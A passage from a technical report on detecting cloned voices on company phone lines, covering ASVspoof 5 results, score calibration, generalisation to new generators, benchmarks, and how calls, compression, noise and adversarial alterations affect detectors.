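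For systems that also verify the speaker, an EER can mislead. If testers pool strangers and fakes into one group, the result depends on how many of each they happened to include, and adding easy strangers makes the system look better. The architecture-agnostic detection cost function (a-DCF) gives each kind of error its own weight:

a-DCF = α × P_miss + (1 − γ) × P_fa,stranger + γ × P_fa,fake

"Architecture-agnostic" means the measure works for any system that returns one final score. The contest organizers assumed that 94.05% of attempts came from the right person, 0.95% from strangers and 5% from fakes, and they penalized either kind of wrong acceptance ten times as heavily as a wrong rejection. These settings give α ≈ 1.58 and γ ≈ 0.84, so the error rate on fakes gets about five times the weight of the error rate on strangers. As with the DCF, a system that accepts everyone scores 1.

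Wang and colleagues report that the organizers' speaker verifier had a minimum a-DCF of 0.687 without a detector, while the best combined system reached 0.076. Such figures depend heavily on the test recordings. *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM tasks* (Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a combined system entered in another contest, WildSpoof, where its a-DCF was 0.05 on the preliminary test set and 0.22 on the final one.

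### Calibration: the best detector that accepted everything

A detector can separate real from fake very well and still make useless decisions. The clearest example comes from two ASVspoof 5 entries that the organizers labelled T45 and T27. T45 is the ensemble by Chen and colleagues, and T27 is the one by Stourbe and colleagues. Wang and colleagues report these results for the part of the contest that allowed pretrained models:

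| Measure | T45 | T27 |
|---|---|---|
| EER | 2.59% | 3.42% |
| Minimum DCF | 0.075 | 0.094 |
| Actual DCF | 1.000 | 0.138 |
| C_llr | 0.79 | 0.19 |

T45 did best on the first two measures. But its scores all lay between 0 and 1, like probabilities, so at the preset threshold of −0.64 it accepted every recording. Its actual DCF was therefore the same as if it had done no detection at all.

Assuming a different share of fakes would mostly not have helped. With the contest's costs, T45 distinguishes real speech from fake only if the assumed share is between about 9% and 21%. Below that range, the threshold is less than 0 and T45 accepts everything, while above it the threshold is more than 1 and T45 rejects everything. A company that installed T45, expected 1% of its callers to be fakes and used the textbook threshold would have had no protection.

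The scores still contained the information, but on the wrong scale. Wang and colleagues applied the logit function, log(y / (1 − y)), which maps scores between 0 and 1 onto the whole range of positive and negative numbers. The table shows its effect on four invented scores at the contest's threshold of −0.64.

| Original score | Decision before | Score after logit | Decision after |
|---|---|---|---|
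| 0.05 | Accept | −2.94 | Reject |
| 0.30 | Accept | −0.85 | Reject |
| 0.50 | Accept | 0.00 | Accept |
| 0.95 | Accept | 2.94 | Accept |

This largely repaired T45 without retraining the detector. T45's costs fell sharply across the range of preset thresholds and came closer to the best that any rescaling could achieve. The logit keeps all recordings in the same order, so the EER and the minimum DCF did not change, which is why neither measure had shown the problem.

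The logit suits only scores that behave like probabilities. T27 used a more general method, logistic regression, which learns from labeled recordings how to stretch and shift the scores. Stourbe and colleagues fitted it on 103,859 development recordings, separate from those they used to compare their models. *ASASVIcomtech* (2024) reports that another entrant also tried beta calibration, which seems better suited to scores within a fixed range.

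In fairness to T45's team, the contest ranked entries by minimum DCF and encouraged but did not require calibrated scores. Three of the top five entries in that part of the contest had an actual DCF of 1.000. But a detector can also be badly calibrated by accident. Firc and colleagues tested two variants of their detector that a buyer could hardly have told apart by EER, which was 5.25% for one and 5.27% for the other on ASVspoof 5. The first had an actual DCF of 0.194 and the second had 1.900, the value a detector would get by rejecting everything.

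Calibration also doesn't necessarily carry over to new recordings. In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) took a public detector that combines XLS-R with AASIST and set its threshold on the kind of data it was built for, where its EER was 0.21%. They then tested it on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake clips of public figures from the internet. At the old threshold, it accepted only 0.3% of the fakes but rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech, so a company's agent using it would have refused most real customers. The EER on the new clips was 11.2%, which made the detector look weaker but still usable.

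A company could recalibrate the detector on its own calls, but only if it knew which of them were fake. Zhou and Wang tried several methods that don't need labels. The most successful on In-the-Wild treated the top quarter of scores as genuine and the bottom quarter as fake, and moved the threshold accordingly. Wrong rejections fell from 78.7% to 47.3%, while wrong acceptances rose to 1.5%. On another collection, where 96% of the recordings were fakes, the same method accepted every fake, because most of the top quarter were fakes too. A company's phone line probably has the opposite imbalance. If 99% of callers are genuine, nearly all of the bottom quarter are genuine, and the method would treat real customers as fakes.

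## How detectors fare on synthesis methods they were not trained on

A company can train its detector only on fakes that already exist, so a fraudster may be using cloning software that the detector was not trained on. ZONOS3-Mini, the cloning model that runs on a phone, came out in November 2026, so a detector finished that summer was probably not trained on its output. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, describes new forms of generated speech as one of two fundamental problems for detectors. The other is that every detector labels some genuine speech as fake.

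Detectors' published error rates on synthesis methods they were not trained on range from well under 1% to about 50%, which is no better than chance. Most of that variation seems to come from differences in the detectors' training data and the test data.

### The ASVspoof contests

Many of these numbers come from the ASVspoof contests, which made it standard to train detectors on one set of attacks and test them on another. The first contest, in 2015, covered text-to-speech and voice conversion, and the second, in 2017, covered replayed recordings. The third, in 2019, covered all three and added speech from neural generators. More than half of its 63 teams reported beating the organizers' two baseline detectors, according to *ASVspoof 2019* (2019). In 2021 the organizers added compression and telephone transmission because earlier recordings had been relatively free of both, according to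 *ASVspoof 2021* (2022). All these contests took their genuine speech from only about 100 people in studio conditions.

For ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues switched to home recordings of almost 2,000 people. The contributors who made the fakes could test them against stand-in detectors. The organizers then divided the recordings into three parts. The table combines the organizers' counts with the types of attack that Kurnaz and colleagues list.

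| Part | Speakers | Genuine recordings | Fakes | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | 18,797 | 163,560 | 8 text-to-speech |
| Development | 785 | 31,334 | 109,616 | 5 text-to-speech, 3 voice conversion |
| Test (detectors alone) | 737 | 138,688 | 542,086 | 16 of both types, some with adversarial changes |

No speaker or attack appears in more than one part, so every fake in the test comes from an attack that was not in the training data. But some of the sixteen test attacks are related. Seven are adversarial, meaning that software altered the speech to mislead a detector or a speaker verifier, and some of these seven are versions of other test attacks. A18, for example, is A17 with a filter added.

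The 53 teams could enter under two sets of rules. In the closed condition, they could train detectors only on the contest's training data. In the open condition, they could also use outside data and pretrained models, as long as these shared no speakers or recordings with the test data. This ruled out models pretrained on Libri-Light, a large audiobook collection that includes some of the test speakers. Error rates were clearly lower in the open condition.

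The hardest attack to detect in the closed condition was A19, which used MaryTTS, one of the oldest systems tested. MaryTTS joins snippets of recorded speech, so its output probably lacks the traces of neural synthesis that detectors had learned to find in the training fakes. The easiest attacks were A21 and A29, both modern systems that copy a voice from a short clip. In the open condition, A19 was among the easiest. The pretrained models had learned from large amounts of real speech, which may have made the joins easier to detect.

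The hardest attack to detect in the open condition was A28, which used the free voice-cloning system YourTTS. Even among the better half of the entries, the typical minimum DCF on A28 was 0.33, where a detector that accepts everything scores 1. An average over sixteen attacks therefore understates the danger from a fraudster who tries several free systems and keeps the one that gets through.

### The same detectors on other recordings

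After the contest, the organizers invited the top five teams in the open condition to run their detectors on other collections. All but the winner, T45, accepted. Each collection supplied 3,000 genuine recordings and 3,000 fakes. The table gives the equal error rates.

| Test recordings | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.8% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
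| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% | 17.3% | 16.7% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 15.7% | 18.7% | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed audio | 11.6% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 14.7% | 13.4% | 10.2% | 6.9% |

Away from ASVspoof 5, only one result was below 10%: T43's 6.9% on In-the-Wild, the collection of public figures' speech from the internet.

New synthesis methods can't be the main reason for this, since the 2015 fakes were about a decade old. The genuine speech also differed, because the earlier contests took it from VCTK, a collection of sentences read in a studio, rather than from home recordings. A detector might do badly because it misses unfamiliar fakes or because it flags unfamiliar genuine speech, and the equal error rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

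Wang and colleagues also trained one detector design, based on wav2vec 2.0, on different combinations of the ASVspoof training sets, and tested each version on 14 collections. The "pooled" row shows the result of combining the scores from all 14 collections and using one threshold.

| Test recordings | Trained on 2015 | Trained on 2019 | Trained on ASVspoof 5 | Trained on 2015 and ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
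| ASVspoof 2019 | 11.7% | 6.4% | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 19.6% | 10.9% | 10.6% | 12.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 12.3% | 10.7% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Codecfake | 36.5% | 34.1% | 21.7% | 25.9% |
| SONAR | 19.2% | 33.0% | 25.6% | 15.5% |
| All 14 collections, pooled | 26.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% | 12.7% |

Training on ASVspoof 5 gave an error rate of 10.6% on its own test set, barely better than the 10.9% from training on the 2019 data. This may be because the organizers kept the attacks in the training and test sets separate. More training data didn't always help. Adding the 2015 training set to ASVspoof 5 lowered the pooled error rate to 12.7%, but using all three sets raised it to about 14%. No combination got below 21% on Codecfake, whose fakes come from neural codecs.

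The 2.5% error rate on In-the-Wild is surprisingly good. The four contest entries had error rates of 6.9% to 14.7% on a sample of the same collection, and their teams also had the ASVspoof 5 training data. The details of training evidently matter a great deal, so you can't predict how a detector will do elsewhere just by knowing what data its supplier used.

The worst results come from fakes posted on social media. In *ML-ITW* (2026), Li, Xue and colleagues collected 24,529 short clips of 180 public figures, in 14 languages, from seven platforms. About a quarter were fakes, mostly from unknown generators. Eleven published detectors had equal error rates of 40% to 50% on these clips. One, which combined XLS-R with AASIST, had a rate of 0.15% on ASVspoof 2019, 7.25% on In-the-Wild and 49.4% on the new clips.

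New generators are only part of what makes these clips hard to classify. The platforms had compressed the audio, many clips were in languages that the detectors had not trained on, and the average clip lasted only about four seconds. Some labels may also be wrong, because the researchers counted a clip as fake if the post said so or if, after checking reliable sources, they found that the words clearly clashed with the person's known views.

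### Eight new generators

Hong and colleagues tested new generators more directly. They trained a detector, again XLS-R with AASIST, on 30 Mandarin speakers and on clones from the three systems they had used against speaker verification. Its equal error rate was 0.83% on ten other speakers, with clones from the same three systems. The rate rose to 24.84% when they added speech from eight newer text-to-speech systems to the test.

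This thirtyfold rise rests on only 326 clips, of which 157 were genuine and 169 synthetic. At the equal-error threshold, the detector would have rejected about 39 of the genuine clips and accepted about 42 of the fakes. The usual formula for sampling error gives

1.96 × √(0.2484 × 0.7516 / 169) ≈ 0.065

or about 6.5 percentage points either way. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula treats the clips as independent. With about 21 fakes per generator, one unusually easy or difficult generator could move the result by several points. Still, sampling error can't account for a rise from under 1% to about 25%.

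It is less clear how much of the rise came from the generators themselves. Most of the added clips came from closed or demonstration-only systems, so they probably also differed from the training recordings in microphone, compression and perhaps language. The researchers listened for patterns in the errors and found that many involved diffusion models, which produce speech by gradually refining noise. Those clips had natural rhythm and breathing, and lacked the phase flaws that the detector had apparently learned to detect. This explanation is reasonable but rests on manual inspection of a small number of errors.

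The same detector did much better on two other kinds of unfamiliar speech. Its equal error rates were 3.48% and 4.59% on the two ASVspoof 2021 collections, although these were in English and their fakes came from other generators. These rates are surprisingly low, given that the four ASVspoof 5 entries had rates of 10.6% to 25.6% on samples of the same collections. They show at least that a detector's accuracy doesn't always collapse on methods missing from its training data. The newest methods may leave fewer traces in common with the old ones.

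A detector can also work on one new generator and fail on another. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested four public detectors on 12,000 clips made with three recent systems: Dia2, which produces speech while the text is still arriving; Maya1, which is built on a language model; and the lightweight MeloTTS. A detector based on Whisper, a speech recognition model, did badly on the Maya1 clips, while others had different weaknesses. The researchers also report that a detector sold by their employer, UncovAI, separated real from fake almost perfectly on all three systems, but that result is harder to trust than the ones for the public detectors because of their commercial interest.

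### Low error rates on 14 collections

Some recent detectors have far lower error rates on many of the same tests. The usual place to compare them is Speech DF Arena, a public leaderboard that scores each detector on 14 collections. When it opened, many systems did well on particular collections but struggled on unseen ones (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, *Speech DF Arena*, 2025).

The leaderboard gives two summary error rates. The average rate is the mean of the error rates for each collection, using the best threshold for that collection. The pooled rate, which determines the ranking, uses one threshold for all collections. The two can differ widely. When the operators of Speech DF Arena revised the scores of a detector from the company Whispeak, its average rate rose only from 3.05% to 3.17%, but its pooled rate rose from 3.00% to 8.06%. The pooled rate is more useful to a company because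 its agent can't choose a new threshold for every kind of recording.

*Teffic-Audio* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with a pooled rate of 1.454%, lower than that of any system on the public leaderboard when the paper came out in July. The nearest were commercial detectors from Modulate (1.586%), Resemble AI (2.099%) and Hiya (2.324%). The original AASIST had a pooled rate of 32.8%. Modulate's detector had the lowest average rate, 1.104% compared with 1.236% for Teffic-Audio. On 19 August, a page from Modulate (2026) still listed its own detector first on both measures, so the leaderboard evidently didn't include Teffic-Audio's result then.

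Teffic-Audio's 1.454% error rate does not measure performance on unseen synthesis methods alone, because ten of the 14 test sets come from collections or contests whose training data the team had used. These include ASVspoof 2019, ASVspoof 5, Codecfake, LibriSeVoc, and the Chinese ADD contests of 2022 and 2023. Lin and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, but point out that many of these test sets still contain generators or processing absent from their training sets. This is certainly true of ASVspoof 5, where Teffic-Audio's error rate was 1.4%.

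Of the four remaining collections, the two from ASVspoof 2021 take their genuine speech from VCTK, as does the 2019 training data. The other two, In-the-Wild and SONAR, are the best evidence because neither is listed as training data. Teffic-Audio's rates on them were 1.3% and 0.25%, so familiar test sets don't fully explain its low overall rate.

The makers of most clips in In-the-Wild are unknown, so some clips may come from generators that were also in the training data, which included 58 from one multilingual collection and 30 from another. In-the-Wild also dates from 2022, before most of the software that a fraudster would use today was released. A low error rate on it shows that a detector can handle unfamiliar recordings of older fakes, but not that it can handle a cloning model from last month.

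### Tests with newer voices

In November 2026, Neural Defend, a company that sells detectors, published a much larger test. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) ran 5.6 million recordings from ten public collections through the company's product, with the same settings throughout. The equal error rate was 0.14% on ASVspoof 5, compared with 2.59% for the contest's winner. It was 0.23% on SpeechFake, which had fakes from 31 generators, and 1.62% on a set of 17 recent systems built on neural codecs. On the social media clips from *ML-ITW*, it was 11.05%, far below the published detectors' 40% to 50% but about eighty times the rate on ASVspoof 5.

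The researchers did not adjust the product for any of the collections, but its training data may still have included fakes from the same generators. A supplier that has been gathering fakes for years has probably come across many of those generators.

The misses also cluster in a few generators. Of the 302 fakes that ARCAS missed in ASVspoof 5, 146 came from YourTTS, which was also the hardest attack for the contest entries. In another collection, made by passing genuine speech through 31 neural codecs, ARCAS caught everything from 28 codecs but missed a third of the output from one, a version of DAC. Some cloning models use codecs of this kind to produce their sound, though re-encoding genuine speech isn't itself cloning.

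On the social media clips, ARCAS missed 21% of the fakes, usually by a wide margin. Half of the missed fakes scored below 0.007 on a scale where 1 means certainly fake. A company therefore couldn't catch most of them by choosing a stricter threshold or by having a person check only the calls with borderline scores.

Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, tests detectors on modern commercial voices. It publishes the audio but keeps the labels private, and developers submit their detectors' answers. In the first round, detectors from Resemble AI and Aurigin AI were right more than 96% of the time, according to Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*. Selvarajan and colleagues report that by late October 2026, thirteen systems were above 95%, and ARCAS led the 28 entries with 99.93%. Academic detectors did not keep up, and newer training data alone was not enough to close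 the gap. In a later round, Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* found that the accuracy of some public models came only from the even split between real and fake clips, which lets a detector that always returns the same answer score 50%.

Private labels make it harder to train for the test, but detectors may already have been trained on the genuine speech in it. The real clips came from VCTK, LJ Speech and LibriTTS, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026). All three are public collections of people reading aloud in English, and many developers use them in training. A detector could score well partly by recognizing how these recordings sound. Someone could also cheat by looking the clips up, though there is no sign that anyone did. A 99.93% score on read speech is also weak evidence of how often the same detector would wrongly reject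 a genuine caller, such as a finance director phoning from a car.

DFBench, another leaderboard, also uses test data that developers can't train on. Its 2025 leader, Resemble AI, identified 98.9% of the fakes but also labeled 5.6% of the real speech as fake.

### Why detectors fail on new fakes

One explanation is that detectors learn the traces of particular software, and new software leaves different ones. Selvarajan and colleagues showed how much a detector can depend on such traces, using recordings in which one of two AI editors had replaced a single word. When only the edited word was synthetic, the detector ARCAS flagged 31% of the files from one editor and 37% from the other. When the whole file had also passed through the editor's codec, ARCAS flagged every file, although the edits were the same. So it was responding mainly to the codec's traces throughout the file. ARCAS would presumably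 have much more trouble catching a cloning system that leaves no such traces.

Another explanation is that detectors learn shortcuts from their training data. If all the genuine recordings come from one source, a detector can learn to recognize that source. Wang and colleagues report that researchers have often criticized ASVspoof for relying on a single collection of genuine speech, but they defend the practice for training data. They argue that when the genuine speech is uniform, a detector is more likely to learn the traces of synthesis than incidental differences between microphones or rooms. They suggest varying the test data instead.

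The third explanation is simply that the training data are too narrow, and it has the most direct evidence. Li and colleagues kept their detector's design and settings fixed and trained it on eight collections in turn. On the social media clips, the equal error rate was 49.4% after training on ASVspoof 2019 and 27.7% after training on SpoofCeleb, a collection based on celebrities' speech. Lin and colleagues made an even more striking comparison, using the small AASIST network from 2021:

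| Test recordings | Public AASIST | AASIST with Teffic-Audio's training |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 43.0% | 2.2% |
| SONAR | 57.5% | 7.3% |

Both versions used the same network, so its design did not cause the public version to fail on In-the-Wild. But the new training made the network much worse on the 2019 contest, probably because one that small can't hold everything it needs for every kind of recording. Teffic-Audio, which is about two thousand times larger, had an error rate of 0.24% on the same contest.

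These results don't rule out the other two explanations. Broader training data contain more kinds of synthesis traces and fewer reliable shortcuts, so they would help whichever explanation is correct.

### What the remedies have gained

Broader data have produced the largest gains so far, although the quantity of data is only part of the reason. Lin and colleagues added one step at a time to Teffic-Audio's training:

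| Training, with each step added to the last | All 14 collections, pooled | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild | SONAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the public collections of real and fake speech | 7.2% | 19.7% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Draw equally from each generator and source | 6.5% | 17.8% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Add more genuine speech | 5.4% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Alter the audio in many ways | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

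The last step brought most of the improvement in the pooled rate. It imitates room echo, background noise, compression and lost data packets, so it mostly prepares a detector for changes in how speech reaches it. It barely changed the rate on In-the-Wild, which merging the collections had already cut to 1.4%. A detector with a very low pooled rate may therefore handle bad phone lines well but not necessarily give much extra protection against new cloning software.

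Another remedy is post-training, in which developers train a pretrained speech model on a large mixture of real and fake speech before adapting it to a particular task. It works on the same principle as broader data, and developers can reuse the resulting model. But AntiDeepfake, a public model of this kind, was right only 55.43% of the time on a new Chinese collection of speech played through loudspeakers, according to *ReplayFactor* (2026).

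Developers can also make fake speech for training by reconstructing genuine speech with a vocoder, as T45's team did, or with a neural codec. Selvarajan and colleagues quote results from CodecFake+, a collection built for this purpose. Detectors not trained on reconstructed speech had equal error rates of 19% to 37% on speech from codec-based cloning systems. The best detector trained on reconstructed speech, along with ASVspoof 5, had a rate of 8.07%.

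A detector's accuracy depends heavily on which vocoder, the software that reconstructs the audio, produced its training data. In results quoted from ShiftySpeech, another collection, a detector trained on output from the vocoder HiFi-GAN had an average error rate of 9.14%, while the same design trained on WaveGlow's output had a rate of 32.37%. Developers can't know which vocoder will most resemble next year's cloning software.

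Other researchers change the training method or the measurements so that the detector depends less on any one source. This is called domain generalization, or domain adaptation when the detector is adjusted to particular sources. *Conflict-Aware Meta-Learning for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses meta-learning, which typically treats some training sources as unfamiliar so that the network learns to handle a change. The paper argues that altering the audio, the usual alternative, may not prepare a detector for a fundamentally new synthesis algorithm. The detector in *Domain-Adaptive Dual-Gating Mixture of Experts for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains several small specialist networks and chooses among them according to the sound of each recording.

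Xu (2026), in *What Survives the Codec Shift*, tested twelve candidate measurements to find ones that still work on unseen codecs. A pretrained speech model did best overall, but on unseen codecs the best results came from analyzing what remained of a recording after software had removed the voice. A detector that used this residue had an equal error rate on unseen codecs 60.9% lower than that of the best existing system retrained on the same data. This is a relative reduction, so it could mean a fall from 20% to about 8% or from 2% to about 0.8%.

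*ReplayFactor* compares the effects of new generators and new equipment on detection. Its detector is trained to classify separately whether speech is synthetic and whether it has been replayed. On the Chinese loudspeaker recordings, it was right 96.95% of the time when the synthesis models were new, 83.00% when the playback or recording devices were new, and 73.75% when both were. In this collection, new devices reduced accuracy more than new generators did. This is consistent with the cross-dataset results, in which detectors did poorly on fakes from 2015.

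### How far the low and high figures conflict

The low and high figures can both be right, because the detectors differed in their training and their tests. Hong and colleagues' 24.84% came from a detector trained on three cloning systems and one collection of Mandarin speech. Teffic-Audio's 1.454% came from a detector trained on more than a million fakes from well over a hundred generators, and tested on many related recordings. Broadly trained detectors usually do far better than others on the same test, as on In-the-Wild, but even a good detector's error rate can vary from 0.14% to 11.05% across tests.

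The 40% to 50% error rates probably overstate what a company choosing a detector today should expect. They come from academic systems, most of them trained on data from 2019, and the best commercial products are clearly better. But the lowest error rates are too low for new cloning software, because none comes from a test in which every generator was known to be newer than the detector. For a good, recently updated product, 1% to 10% seems a reasonable guess on clean recordings of a typical new clone. The rate could be much higher for a particular new generator, and a fraudster can look for one like that.

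A better test is fairly easy to design. The company would ask the supplier when it last trained the detector, and choose cloning software released after that date. It would then clone the voices of some consenting employees, record the same people saying the same words, and send both sets of recordings through its own phone system. The speakers, words and line would be the same in both sets, so synthesis would be the main difference. If the detector missed about 5% of the clones, roughly 450 independent cloned clips would be enough to measure that rate to within two percentage points. The result would hold only for the software tested, so the company would have to repeat the test as new cloning systems came out.

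## How phone lines, noise and deliberate evasion affect detection

The caller's device, the phone network and the company's own equipment all change a voice, real or cloned, before it reaches a detector on the company's phone line. Most of the low error rates in published tests come from recordings that never went through a call.

### What a call does to speech

*RTCFake* (Xue, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens to speech in a typical internet call. The caller's software suppresses noise, cancels echo and compresses the sound. The network then loses or delays some of the data. At the other end, software decodes the sound, adjusts the volume and may add high frequencies that the call didn't carry.

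Older telephone lines also remove much of the sound. They take 8,000 samples a second, which can't represent frequencies above 4,000 Hz, and typically pass only 300 to 3,400 Hz. Each stage can remove evidence of synthesis or leave similar traces in genuine speech. Most of the table is inferred from how the stages work, since few tests isolate them.

| Stage | Evidence it can remove | How it can make genuine speech look synthetic |
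|---|---|---|
| Narrow bandwidth | Traces at high frequencies | The missing frequencies may look odd to a detector trained on full-range speech |
| Lossy coding | Fine detail, including phase | Many speech codecs rebuild the voice from a short description, much as a vocoder does |
| Packet loss | Any traces in the lost moments | Patched gaps can resemble the joins in spliced speech |
| Noise suppression | Faint traces that the software treats as noise | It can leave unnaturally clean pauses |
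| Added high frequencies | None | That part of the sound really is synthetic |

Xue and colleagues measured the combined effect by sending genuine and fake speech through seven platforms, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram, and recording the received audio. They used one detector design, XLS-R with AASIST, and varied the training data. The table gives equal error rates.

| Training data | Speech before the call | Speech after the call |
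|---|---|---|
| Speech before the call | 5.42% | 13.79% |
| Speech after the call | 9.57% | 8.35% |
| Both, mixed together | 6.09% | 8.57% |
| Both, in matched pairs | 4.84% | 6.77% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 42.49% | 44.92% |

The detector trained only on speech that had not passed through a call had error rates ranging from 6.79% on Zoom to 20.40% on QQ, a Chinese messaging service. Training on the matched pairs helped because it pushed the detector to represent each speech sound the same way before and after the call. Calling software has to keep words intelligible, so a call changes these representations less than it changes the fine detail of the audio.

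In the last row, the detector trained on ASVspoof 5 did so badly on this collection's fakes that the phone call made little further difference. Training on phone audio can't make up for training on fakes unlike the ones the detector will face.

There is even less evidence for commercial detectors. Podonos has released two telephone versions of its test clips, one imitating landlines and older mobile calls and the other imitating 4G and 5G calls. In November 2026, *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* reported that no results for either had come out. A company therefore can't tell from the 99.93% accuracy on the original clips how well the same product would do on its phone line.

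### Compression in ASVspoof 5

The ASVspoof 5 organizers compressed part of the test set but none of the training set. Wang and colleagues list eleven conditions, including compression with the Opus, AMR and Speex speech codecs at several bitrates, and a simulated call to a call centre over the public telephone network.

The hardest condition was Encodec, a codec built on a neural network, whether alone or after MP3. The 8 kHz codecs came next, followed by the conventional 16 kHz ones. Wang and colleagues give the contest results as minimum detection costs, on which a detector that accepts everything scores 1:

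- In the closed condition, without outside data, the best entry scored 0.35 on Encodec and the second best 0.55.
- In the open condition, the top three entries scored below 0.2 on Encodec. The median for the better half of entries was 0.26, compared with less than 0.2 for every other kind of compression.

Encodec is not a normal telephone codec, and the organizers left it out of the track on telephone speaker verification. The 8 kHz results matter more to an agent on an ordinary phone line, but even those results assume the best possible threshold.

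Compression did the most damage where the detector had been doing well. These are the equal error rates of the organizers' own AASIST detector:

| Source of the fakes | Uncompressed | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| XTTS (A29) | 1.2% | 11.2% |
| A21 | 6.6% | 20.5% |
| YourTTS (A28) | 23.2% | 35.1% |
| MaryTTS (A19) | 62.6% | 59.3% |
| All sixteen attacks | 25.3% | 30.6% |

The overall rate rose by only about five points, but the rate for XTTS rose ninefold. A supplier could truthfully say that compression has a small average effect on its detector, even if compression badly weakens the detector against the software a particular fraudster uses.

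Compression also raised the equal error rate of the organizers' speaker verifier against ordinary strangers from 2.2% to 6.0%, so a company that uses both checks can't rely on one to stay accurate when a bad line weakens the other.

Some features of speech survive compression. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) describes a detector that uses four statistics about the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract. Its error rate stayed almost constant across seven codec and line conditions. But the detector isn't accurate enough to use alone, so the paper presents it as a way to help explain why a voice was judged fake, for example in court.

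### Background noise

Hong and colleagues added noise to their test at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, meaning the speech was ten times as powerful as the noise. People can usually follow speech easily at that level. The detector's equal error rate rose from 0.83% to 16.24%. When they trained it with RawBoost, which distorts the training recordings, the rate fell to 2.55% in noise and 0.53% on clean speech.

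The 2.55% figure is probably too optimistic for real calls. The fakes came from the same three cloning systems as the training data, so the test included noise but no new cloning software. RawBoost is also unreliable, since Stourbe and colleagues got poor results with it. When Xue and colleagues tested their best detector on kinds of noise it had not trained on, its error rate rose from 3.88% on clean speech to between 9.30% (coffee-shop noise) and 13.40% (echo).

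A fraudster can also choose to call from somewhere noisy. A company should therefore give a detector's score less weight when the line is noisy, even if the score indicates high confidence.

### When genuine speech passes through a neural codec

Neural codecs make it harder to say what counts as synthetic speech. The encoder turns speech into a short series of codes, and the decoder generates new sound from them. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) notes that developers use the same codecs in speech generators. A cloning model can produce the codes itself and pass them to the same decoder, so genuine speech and clones can carry the same traces.

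ASVspoof 5 counts speech as fake only if text-to-speech or voice conversion produced it, so a genuine recording still counts as genuine after passing through the neural codec Encodec. Some participants questioned this definition, and Wang and colleagues accept that it will have to change as the technology does. Liu and Cernak (2026) point out in *StreamMark* that it is also unclear whether a detector should flag genuine speech that an AI noise filter has cleaned up.

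Neural compression also creates a problem for one of the more successful ways to detect unfamiliar fakes, which is to train detectors on genuine speech that a neural codec has reconstructed. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that detectors trained this way degraded most under neural compression and more often flagged legitimately compressed real speech as fake. This is to be expected, since their training data labeled this kind of speech as fake.

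Changing the codec may help. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a codec adapted to preserve the evidence that detectors use. The codec substantially reduced detection errors at low bitrates, even for detectors that weren't used to design it. But a company receiving calls can't choose the codec in the caller's app.

For the €50,000 payment, it matters whether the director meant to give the instruction, and codec traces can't show that. A noise filter leaves the director's words intact, and some legitimate callers use a fully synthetic voice.

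### Speech altered to mislead the software

Codecs and noise mostly harm detection by accident, whereas the ASVspoof 5 test included seven adversarial attacks designed to cause errors. Three targeted a detector, three targeted a speaker verifier and one targeted both.

The table compares three of them with the same fakes before alteration. It gives the equal error rate for the organizers' AASIST detector and for their verifier when it is tested on fakes.

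| Target of the alteration | Detector, before and after | Verifier, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Detector (A17 to A18) | 16.4% → 50.0% | 44.6% → 34.3% |
| Verifier (A26 to A27) | 31.4% → 27.6% | 15.8% → 34.7% |
| Both (A17 to A30) | 16.4% → 42.9% | 44.6% → 41.1% |

The first attack reduced the detector's accuracy to chance but made the fakes somewhat less likely to pass the verifier. The second had the opposite effect. This is a good reason to use both checks, although the attack aimed at both left each with an error rate above 40%.

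The detector's result is close to a worst case, because the organizers tuned the attack against AASIST, the same detector they tested. For the verifier, they tuned it against a different model from the one they tested, and it still worked, so a fraudster may not need a copy of the company's own software. Phone compression doesn't reliably remove the alteration. The detector's error rate on A18 was 52.2% without compression and 49.1% with it.

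Better detectors were much more resistant to these attacks. In the open condition, adversarial fakes were still generally harder to detect than ordinary ones, but by a far smaller margin.

The altered speech also tends to sound bad, because the attacks optimize a score rather than naturalness. Wang and colleagues ran an automatic predictor of sound quality on the recordings, and its ratings alone separated the seven adversarial attacks from genuine speech with equal error rates of 0.8% to 13.0%. They suggest combining such a predictor with a conventional detector. The predictor could not replace the detector, because its error rate on ordinary YourTTS clones was 56%. A fraudster could presumably also design an attack that preserves sound quality.

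### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern, usually too faint for people to notice, that software adds to sound and a matching detector can find later. If a company watermarks everything its speech generator produces, a phone agent with the right detector can recognize that speech without looking for accidental traces of synthesis. A reliable match is good evidence that the speech is synthetic, but it doesn't show that the caller is a fraudster.

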